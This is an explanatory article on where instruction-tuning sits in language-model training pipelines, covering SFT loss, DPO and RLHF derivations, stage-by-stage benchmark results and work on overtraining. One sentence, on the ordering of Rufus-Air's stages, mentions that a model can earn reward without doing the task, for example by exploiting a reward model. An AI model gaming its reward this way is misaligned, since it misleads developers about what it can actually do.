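# Instruction-tuning within the training pipeline of language models, and what later training does to its effects

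## The stages of training and the place of instruction-tuning

Instruction-tuning is supervised training that teaches a language model to answer requests. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on trillions of words, and they usually follow it with further training. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights (the model's adjustable numbers). Along the way, developers save and test copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

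*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of instruction-tuning with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, a reasonable guess at how a page that opens with such a question would go on. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

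### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining uses web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting model continues text. Pretraining is much larger than the stages that follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. For the first release of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, building the base model took about 47 days and all later training took about nine.

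Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data and the schedule. According to *ReMiT* (2026), general web text gives way to a higher-quality mixture with more code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls quickly to almost zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage used 5–10 per cent of the base model's training compute in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for a phase that is shorter than pretraining, longer than the fine-tuning that follows, and still mixes in general pretraining data. The paper uses "continued pretraining" for training that drops the general data entirely, which did worse than mid-training in its experiments on code and maths.

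A short stage can still change a model a lot. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went from 23.5 to 59.8 on a group of maths benchmarks over 100 billion tokens of mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in that mix to prepare the model for post-training, which is all the training after the base model is finished. Their base model had therefore already been trained on many requests and answers before instruction-tuning, and a before-and-after comparison would leave out what it had learned from them. It is less clear how much early instruction data matters. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5 per cent instruction data into the mid-training of a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss after later fine-tuning barely changed on any of four datasets. Code data cut the later loss on code from 2.17 to 1.89. But the model was small, and the experiment measured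 loss, not whether the model followed instructions.

### Instruction-tuning and its loss

Instruction-tuning takes in pairs: a request, and a response written by a person or by another model. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of every response, and implementations commonly divide it by their number. Suppose the target is "The capital of France is Paris", and treat each word as one token. If the model has the question and the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the example and never from the model's own attempt.

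This is the pretraining loss with the prompt left out. The model still sees the prompt as context but isn't penalized for failing to predict it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses the rule as a factor of 1 on every response token and 0 on every prompt token. In a conversation with several turns, only the assistant's turns count toward the loss. Lambert explains that the goal is a model that produces good responses, not one that predicts what users will ask.

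That is sensible, but it doesn't show that zero is the best weight. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed counting the instruction tokens in the loss as well. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) then varied the weights on prompt and response tokens separately, across the range from 0 to 1. They trained 525 models, using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The usual setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) gave the best average score in none of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and full weight on both gave the best score in one.

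The best setting beat the usual one by 6.55 per cent on average. This figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to compare it with the single usual setting. In more than half of the fifteen cases, the gain was under 3 per cent. The reweighted models were also better starting points for the preference training that followed, which is a more interesting result for a pipeline with later stages.

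Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to imitate example responses, token by token, under this loss. Instruction-tuning is one use of SFT, though people often treat the names as synonyms. The same loss also applies when the response is a reasoning trace, with thousands of tokens of working before the answer, or a transcript in which the model calls a search engine or runs a program and reads the result. SFT can also happen more than once. The developers of DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model of 2025, first fine-tuned it on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then ran reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of them general queries, and finished with more reinforcement learning. A score reported "after SFT" for such a model is ambiguous unless the report specifies which round of SFT.

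### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training uses prompts, each with two responses and a judgement of which is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to score the preferred response higher, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods usually keep the model close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier version. KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities over responses differ. Lambert writes that preference training mostly changes a model's style, with a smaller gain in capability.

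Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses, only prompts whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each prompt, the program checks whether a numerical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The trained model succeeds more often on tasks of that kind.

RLVR trains a model on text it generates itself, which is a more fundamental difference from SFT than the reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training on text from elsewhere off-policy and training on the model's own current outputs on-policy. Off-policy examples can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely produce on its own. On-policy training depends on what appears in the model's own attempts, but it corrects the mistakes the model actually makes. SFT is off-policy,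 as is DPO when the response pairs come from a fixed dataset.

### From the last step to one of many

In 2021, instruction-tuning was the last stage of training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term and a model called FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started with a 137-billion-parameter base model and 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions rather than just the tasks it was trained on, they grouped the datasets by type, left one type out of training, and tested the model on it. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

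Models trained on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction-tuning lowered performance on such tasks. The researchers suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up all of these models' capacity. Instruction-tuning also did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which a base model already does.

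T0, a much smaller model, came a month later and reached a similar result. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) trained the 11-billion-parameter model on prompts from a pool written by 36 contributors, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, and they trained it only to generate the output, so the equivalent of prompt masking was built in.

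Instruction-tuning was the last training step for FLAN and T0, so a score taken after it was the score of the finished model. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the first of three steps, followed by a reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace later recipes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds, each with its own SFT and DPO. Tülu 3, from the same year, used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and merge them by multi-teacher distillation, though others still run a single long sequence of training stages.

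### How developers score a checkpoint

Stage-by-stage results often include scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval. IFEval is a benchmark of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required format or a keyword. It measures whether a response follows those instructions exactly, regardless of the quality of the answer. AlpacaEval focuses more on quality. A language model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference system, and the score is the share of comparisons won. A later version adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

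The metric pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 30 per cent of independent tries, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k for larger k is closer to a measure of coverage, meaning how much useful behaviour the model still produces often enough for repeated sampling to find. A training stage can raise one with little effect on the other.

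### A current pipeline: Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) documents a complete post-training pipeline at Amazon. The pipeline starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and has eight consecutive stages. Scores are percentages, and each pair comes from the stage's own before-and-after test.

| Stage | What it trains on | Scores before → after |
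|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | 9.0 million example conversations, including reasoning traces and tool use | After only: IFEval 88.3; GPQA (graduate-level science) 68.2; AIME 2025 (competition maths) 90.8 |
| 2. Reasoning RL | Maths, science and puzzles, with automatic answer checks | GPQA 68.2 → 73.5; AIME 2025 90.8 → 88.0 |
| 3. Coding RL | Programming problems, with test runs | LiveCodeBench (contest programming) 68.6 → 75.9 |
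| 4. Instruction-following RL | Prompts with several constraints and long conversations; checks by program and by a judge model | IFEval 90.5 → 94.5; Multi-challenge (multi-turn conversation) 31.1 → 55.8 |
| 5. General agent | Multi-step tool use in simulated environments | Tau2-Retail (customer service) 74.0 → 83.8 |
| 6. Coding agent | Software and terminal tasks, with test runs | SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) 65.6 → 67.8 |
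| 7. Search agent | Questions that need web research, scored by a judge model | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) 34.2 → 37.2 |
| 8. RLHF | Open-ended prompts, scored by a reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts 83.1 → 89.1; creative writing 38.6 → 53.0 |

The first stage differs greatly from the instruction-tuning of 2021. Of its 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion are assistant tokens and count towards the loss. Maths and coding-agent transcripts together make up 49 per cent of these assistant tokens, and general chat makes up 12 per cent. Benchmark scores levelled off during the first pass through the data, but the loss kept falling, from 0.42 at the end of that pass to 0.34 at the end of the third, so the team could not use it to decide when to stop. They carried forward a checkpoint from the plateau in benchmark scores.

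The later stages are ordered by how easily a model could get the reward without doing the task properly. Stages that use exact checks come early, and the stage that uses a reward model comes last because the reward model is the easiest to exploit. Chang and colleagues say that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights.

Rufus-Air's scores after SFT predicted its final standing fairly well on IFEval but poorly on GPQA. On IFEval, the SFT checkpoint scored 88.3, already above the 83.0 of GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own finished model from the same base, and the finished Rufus-Air scored 95.4. On GPQA, the SFT checkpoint trailed GLM-4.5-Air by 5.7 points, but the finished Rufus-Air leads it by 1.7. The GPQA score also fluctuated during training, from 73.5 after reasoning RL to 67.9 after coding RL and 75.6 at the end. Some of this variation comes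 from measurement, since two evaluations of a single intermediate checkpoint gave 71.1 and 73.4, and no single set of benchmarks was run after every stage. IFEval also cannot detect weakness in multi-turn conversation. Just before the instruction-following stage, the model scored 90.5 on IFEval but only 31.1 on multi-turn conversation, below GLM-4.5-Air's 36.0.

Coding RL raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points but pass@8 by only 2.3, from 85.1 to 87.4. Much of the gain in pass@1 probably came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve within eight tries.

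Olmo 3 has fewer training stages, with the same tests run after each. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report IFEval scores of 83.9 after SFT, 80.6 after DPO, 89.0 after RLVR and 93.8 after a longer run of RLVR. The AlpacaEval scores after the same stages were 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 and 69.1. Repeated runs of these tests typically vary by about one point, so these changes are too large to be noise. AlpacaEval ended at its post-SFT score because DPO added 9.5 points and RLVR then removed them, while IFEval ended about ten points above its post-SFT score. A score taken after instruction-tuning may therefore not predict the finished model's score on the same test.

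## What instruction-tuning changes, and how earlier training limits it

Instruction-tuning might make a base model's existing abilities easier to elicit, or it might teach the model new ones. In the first case, a few good examples should be enough, and a weak base model will make a weak assistant no matter how many examples it is tuned on. In the second, more examples should keep helping and could make up for gaps in pretraining.

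### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A 2023 paper on a model called LIMA gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the view that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. The main evidence was that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues recount in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

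Work on data selection also suggests that instruction-tuning can work well with little data. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared five ways of picking a tenth of an instruction dataset, using two datasets and two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In every case, a judge model preferred the responses of the model trained on the selected tenth to those of the model trained on the full dataset. This may be due as much to bad examples in the full datasets as to how little data a model needs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, however, both models scored higher when trained on all of one dataset than on any selected tenth of it.

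A model that does well after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples may still improve with more. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on many tasks kept improving with much more fine-tuning, and concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis was incomplete. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show when only its output layer is changed. This layer turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Changing it alone was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

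Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced both words with a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, a small set of extra weights or some fine-tuning data. It stores text compressed with the model's own predictions, so a token the model gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token at 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers reported the shortest ones they found.

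Some of the programs were very short. The three base models in the experiment, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. That seems too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so some of the low starting score is probably due to a failure to give answers in the form the test expects.

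The last few points require far longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent with a program the size of a small image file, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full set of its weights.

In the same experiment, post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 on IFEval. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it shortened the program needed for the best GSM8K score from about 5 million bits to about 10,000. These figures cover all of post-training, not just instruction-tuning, and the post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training directly on those tasks. Even so, post-training did more than shorten the program needed to reach the old scores. The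 LIMA hypothesis holds up well as an account of how little it takes to get a good score from a base model, but much less well as a claim that later training teaches almost nothing.

### When a better base model makes a worse assistant

A better base model often makes a better assistant, as one would expect if most of the assistant's ability comes from the base. *DAiSy* (2026) used models of 720 million parameters to test a method for choosing pretraining data. The models trained on the chosen data stayed 2.0 to 4.8 per cent ahead in average accuracy through one to five passes of instruction-tuning.

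Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where the lead reversed. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, taken between 0.04 and 3.1 trillion tokens into its pretraining. They used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 180,000 requests with preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score.

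The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not. When fine-tuned after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the model scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, than when fine-tuned after 2.3 trillion. Its performance was roughly the same as when fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", although the loss is only two or three per cent. They did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but models of that size may need more pretraining before it appears. The smaller model's decline appeared beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. It isn't clear, though, that this ratio determines when the decline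 begins.

Their explanation is that long pretraining leaves the weights more fragile. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the model sometimes learned less from the new examples.

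A simple mathematical model shows how more learning can backfire. Suppose a network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and noise then disturbs its weights. Learning one more feature, of strength σ, changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. The feature itself lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, which costs 2dγ²σ. Late in training, the remaining features are weak. Once σ is smaller than 2dγ², learning another one does more harm than good.

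The number of tokens may not be the only cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the later OLMo-1B checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The damage from fine-tuning rose sharply when the rate began to fall, though they acknowledge that this is a correlation in one model. In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, longer pretraining made the weights more fragile even though the learning rate always ended at zero. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the two causes.

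Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pre-training in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their base models of 1 and 8 billion parameters scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower than the best models trained with a falling rate. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The pattern also held when training included a mid-training stage. At one of the two model sizes, the schedule that scored best after mid-training was 2.5 points behind the constant rate after SFT.

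Mid-training usually lowers the learning rate almost to zero, which may make a base model look slightly better but perform slightly worse after fine-tuning. The experiments therefore give a reason to choose between similar base models by fine-tuning both. They stopped at SFT, so they don't show which model would be better after preference training and reinforcement learning.

### Greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data

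Long pretraining also seems to make the choice of SFT data matter more. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on Anthropic-HH and one on another instruction dataset, Alpaca Farm. When a judge model compared the two copies' responses, the Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining went on, so the gap between the copies widened.

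A developer who compares two SFT datasets on an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate how much the choice will matter for the final base model. The result doesn't show that longer pretraining made both copies worse, since a win rate measures only the gap between them.

Li and colleagues connect this sensitivity with the geometry of the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a text before predicting the next token. Across many texts, these numbers vary in some directions more than others. The effective number of directions is

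exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. Variation spread equally over 100 directions gives 100, and variation along a single direction gives 1. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the Tülu 3.1 recipe, this number rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The researchers suggest that the rise during SFT reflects memorization of particular instructions and responses, which would help on similar requests and hurt on different ones. They describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the geometry is better treated as a clue than as an explanation.

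### What mid-training makes possible

Changing the data before post-training has much larger effects than changing the learning rate. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each, using mixtures of web text, maths, code and science, plus some chat and instruction data. Scores rose by 15 to 40 points on maths benchmarks and by 5 to 12 points on code benchmarks.

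Reinforcement learning worked far better after mid-training. The two together raised the average over six hard maths, code and science benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning applied directly to most of the base models did much less, and left scores on AIME, a competition maths test, near zero. The choice of data also mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Science data in mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a graduate-level science test during reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning data made a difference of less than 2 points.

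This comparison gives mid-training an advantage, because the mid-trained models were trained on 27 billion more tokens, including worked solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled for computation. They trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems set in simple stories, such as counting animals in a zoo. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and the hardest test problems had 15 to 20. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

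Their other experiments suggest why the earlier stages matter so much. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the models could solve when it used problems just beyond those seen in pretraining. On problems that pretraining had already covered well, it made the models more reliable but did not extend that range. The models also needed to see some examples of a setting in pretraining before they could learn to reason in it. When a new kind of story made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry reasoning over to it, but at 1 per cent it succeeded even on the hardest problems.

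The study used tiny models and artificial tasks, and it had no instruction-tuning stage. It supports the general point that later training needs something to build on, but it can't show how much SFT could have supplied in place of mid-training.

Mid-training also doesn't improve everything. Runwal and colleagues report that for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, the fullest mixture raised GSM8K from 56.3 to 74.2 but left IFEval almost unchanged (46.6 before, 46.4 after), despite the chat and instruction data. The average over six general benchmarks also barely changed. GSM8K is one of the six, and its gain offset losses of about 5 points each on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

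### Whether SFT can make up for missing pretraining data

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could leave reasoning data out of pretraining and add it later through instruction-tuning. The study used 8-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. Reasoning data made up 20 per cent of the pretraining mix for every model except one, which had no dedicated reasoning data. All the models then went through SFT on reasoning examples, and two also went through reinforcement learning. The table compares the model pretrained without reasoning data with the one that had the broadest mixture, after SFT on the same high-quality dataset.

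| Average score after | Without reasoning data in pretraining | With it | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 | Maths, science, code and common-sense questions |
| SFT | 29.9 | 51.0 | Maths, science and code, with harder tests added, and IFEval |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 | Similar maths, science and code tests, without IFEval |

The advantage clearly lasted through both later stages. Akter and colleagues conclude that it also grew, but these averages can't establish that because the tests and their weights in the average changed between stages. The change of tests also explains why scores seem to collapse after SFT.

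The researchers then gave the model pretrained without reasoning data twice as much SFT. Its average score reached 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. This is good evidence that more SFT does not easily close the gap, although the experiment did not test whether ten times as much would. Adding SFT data could also do harm. For a model pretrained on the large, diverse reasoning dataset, doubling the mixed-quality SFT data left the average almost unchanged and lowered the maths score by about 5 points.

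In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, adding a small, high-quality dataset to the large, diverse pretraining dataset made no difference to the average score after pretraining, which was 64.1 either way. After SFT, the model that had seen both datasets led by 4.3 points. The paper presents this as a benefit of high-quality data that stays latent until SFT. A simpler possible explanation is that the leading model had already seen the SFT material, which came from the same high-quality dataset, while the other model had not.

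The idea of latent benefits has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* develops a mathematical framework in which diverse pretraining data builds abilities that appear only after post-training. In this framework, SFT works best with a few carefully chosen, difficult examples, and too many can weaken what pretraining built.

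The reasoning data also improved instruction-following. After the same SFT, the model with the broadest pretraining mixture scored 49.8 on IFEval, against 30.6 for the model without reasoning data. This gap is less surprising given that the reasoning data consisted of questions with answers, and the large dataset included conversations with several turns. In effect, the experiment moved a great deal of instruction-style training into pretraining.

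### Why gains over a recent base model are hard to compare with older ones

When FLAN appeared in 2021 and InstructGPT in 2022, deliberate training on requests and answers normally began with instruction-tuning. Comparing a model's scores before and after instruction-tuning gave a reasonable estimate of what such training did. Today, a model may have had much of that training before instruction-tuning, as the Olmo 3 base model had. The *PRISM* mixtures also include Tülu 3 examples originally written or generated for SFT.

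The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) measures how much adding instruction data during pretraining can change a base model's scores. Its developers continued training from one pretraining checkpoint in two separate runs of 50,000 steps. One run used only natural text, and the other was the same except that instruction data made up 7 per cent of the mix. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 7 points, with similar gains on tests of maths and code. The report describes the effect as large enough to reorder public leaderboards. The developers released two base models, one trained with instruction data and one without, so that others can account for the effect when they judge benchmark scores.

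Suppose a model pretrained on natural text scores 50 on MMLU and one pretrained with instruction data scores 57. If instruction-tuning then raises both to 65, the measured gains are 15 and 8 points. A reader who saw only the gains might conclude that the second model's instruction-tuning was about half as effective, although both models finish with the same score.

There is no standard correction for this. Instruction data in the base model's training can reduce the later gain by raising the starting score, as in this example. It can also help the model improve more during SFT, which may be what happened in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. It affects some tests more than others. In the Index experiment it changed the MMLU score, but the smaller amount in the *PRISM* mixtures did not change Granite's IFEval score.

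The same problem affects tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If 1,000 examples are enough to turn a recent base model into a good assistant, this may be because the base model has already trained on millions of other examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this risk in their main experiments by using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before mid-training.

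## How preference training builds on the instruction-tuned model

Preference training usually starts from the instruction-tuned model and also uses it as the reference model. Because the reference model is part of the formula for preference training, we can calculate how much of the instruction-tuned model's behaviour should remain in the ideal case. Scores published for each stage show where real training departs from that ideal.

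### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the model p that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where y is a response that p generates, r(y) is its score from the reward model, and p_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the responses p generates. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of each unit of disagreement.

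In the standard recipe described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the reference model is the SFT model. The penalty for drifting from it is needed partly because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so its scores become less reliable as the model drifts. The penalty also preserves variety, since the reward alone would push the model towards a single top-scoring answer.

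The best possible model under this objective is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, rewrite the objective in terms of p*:

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

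The result is easier to read as a rule about the odds between two responses a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay exactly as instruction-tuning left them. If one earns more, its odds over the other increase by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on β. A rare response gets the same factor as a common one, so it can remain rare even when it is the best available.

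### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.5. Preference training then multiplies their reference probabilities by 1, e² (about 7.4) and e⁴ (about 54.6), and divides each result by their sum. The table compares two instruction-tuned models. SFT has almost removed the best response from model A, while model B still gives it 5 per cent of the time.

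| Response | Reward | Model A after SFT | Model A after preference training | Model B after SFT | Model B after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Good | 1 | 0.299 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best | 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The best response becomes 18 times more likely in model A but still appears only about one time in fifty, while in model B it becomes the most common response.

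After SFT, the two models have average rewards of 0.30 and 0.40, a difference that a small test might not detect. After preference training, the averages are 0.78 and 1.37, so the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.59. The reward model, prompt and β are the same for both models.

Halving β to 0.25 would raise the probability of model A's best response to 15 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 would raise that to 99 per cent. But a low β also amplifies every mistake in the reward model in the same way.

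The formula describes an ideal end point that RLHF may not reach, because RLHF learns only from responses the model generates. If the best response has a probability of 0.001, a hundred samples will miss it about nine times out of ten. Preference pairs from another source can include that response.

### From the objective to DPO

Direct preference optimization starts from the same solution but avoids the reward model. Rearranging the formula for p* gives the reward in terms of the two models:

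r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so computing it would take far too long. It drops out when only the difference between two rewards matters, as in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which RLHF already uses to train reward models. In this model, the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If one response's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers it 73 per cent of the time.

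Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rearranged formula into this model and trained p to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[p(w)/p_ref(w)] − β log[p(l)/p_ref(l)])

Direct preference optimization does not require a separate reward model or sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method applies the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model's probabilities, rather than through an explicit KL term.

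Training normally begins with p equal to p_ref, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69, regardless of how likely the preferred response is. Suppose β is 0.5 and training raises the preferred response's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 while lowering the rejected one's from 0.30 to 0.15. The loss falls to 0.41, but the model is still 75 times more likely to give the rejected response. The loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. A low DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that the model will give the preferred kind of response.

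DPO gives more weight to pairs of responses that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the researchers' tests, the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat RLHF on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The original recipe also takes its response pairs from the SFT model. When developers use someone else's preference data and lack the model that produced it, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the preferred responses. This narrows the mismatch between the reference and the data.

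DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution only if preference judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data. A real dataset covers a small sample of prompts, but each update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, and the DPO loss does not measure the effect on prompts outside the dataset. In the ideal solution, two responses to the same prompt that earn equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the instruction-tuned model, but nothing guarantees this in practice.

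### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Side effects of this sort appeared in the first well-known pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called them an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to do what users want worsens its performance on some tasks people may care about.

InstructGPT began with GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied example responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used a dataset of some 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and preferred the model after reinforcement learning to the SFT model. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they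 preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time.

The team chose its SFT checkpoint with preference training in mind. Loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the data, which is normally when training would stop. But reward model scores and human ratings kept rising, so the researchers trained for 16 passes and selected the checkpoint by reward model score rather than by held-out loss.

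The choice of instruction data also affected performance. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary SFT model on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Those datasets are weighted towards tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering, but these two tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests.

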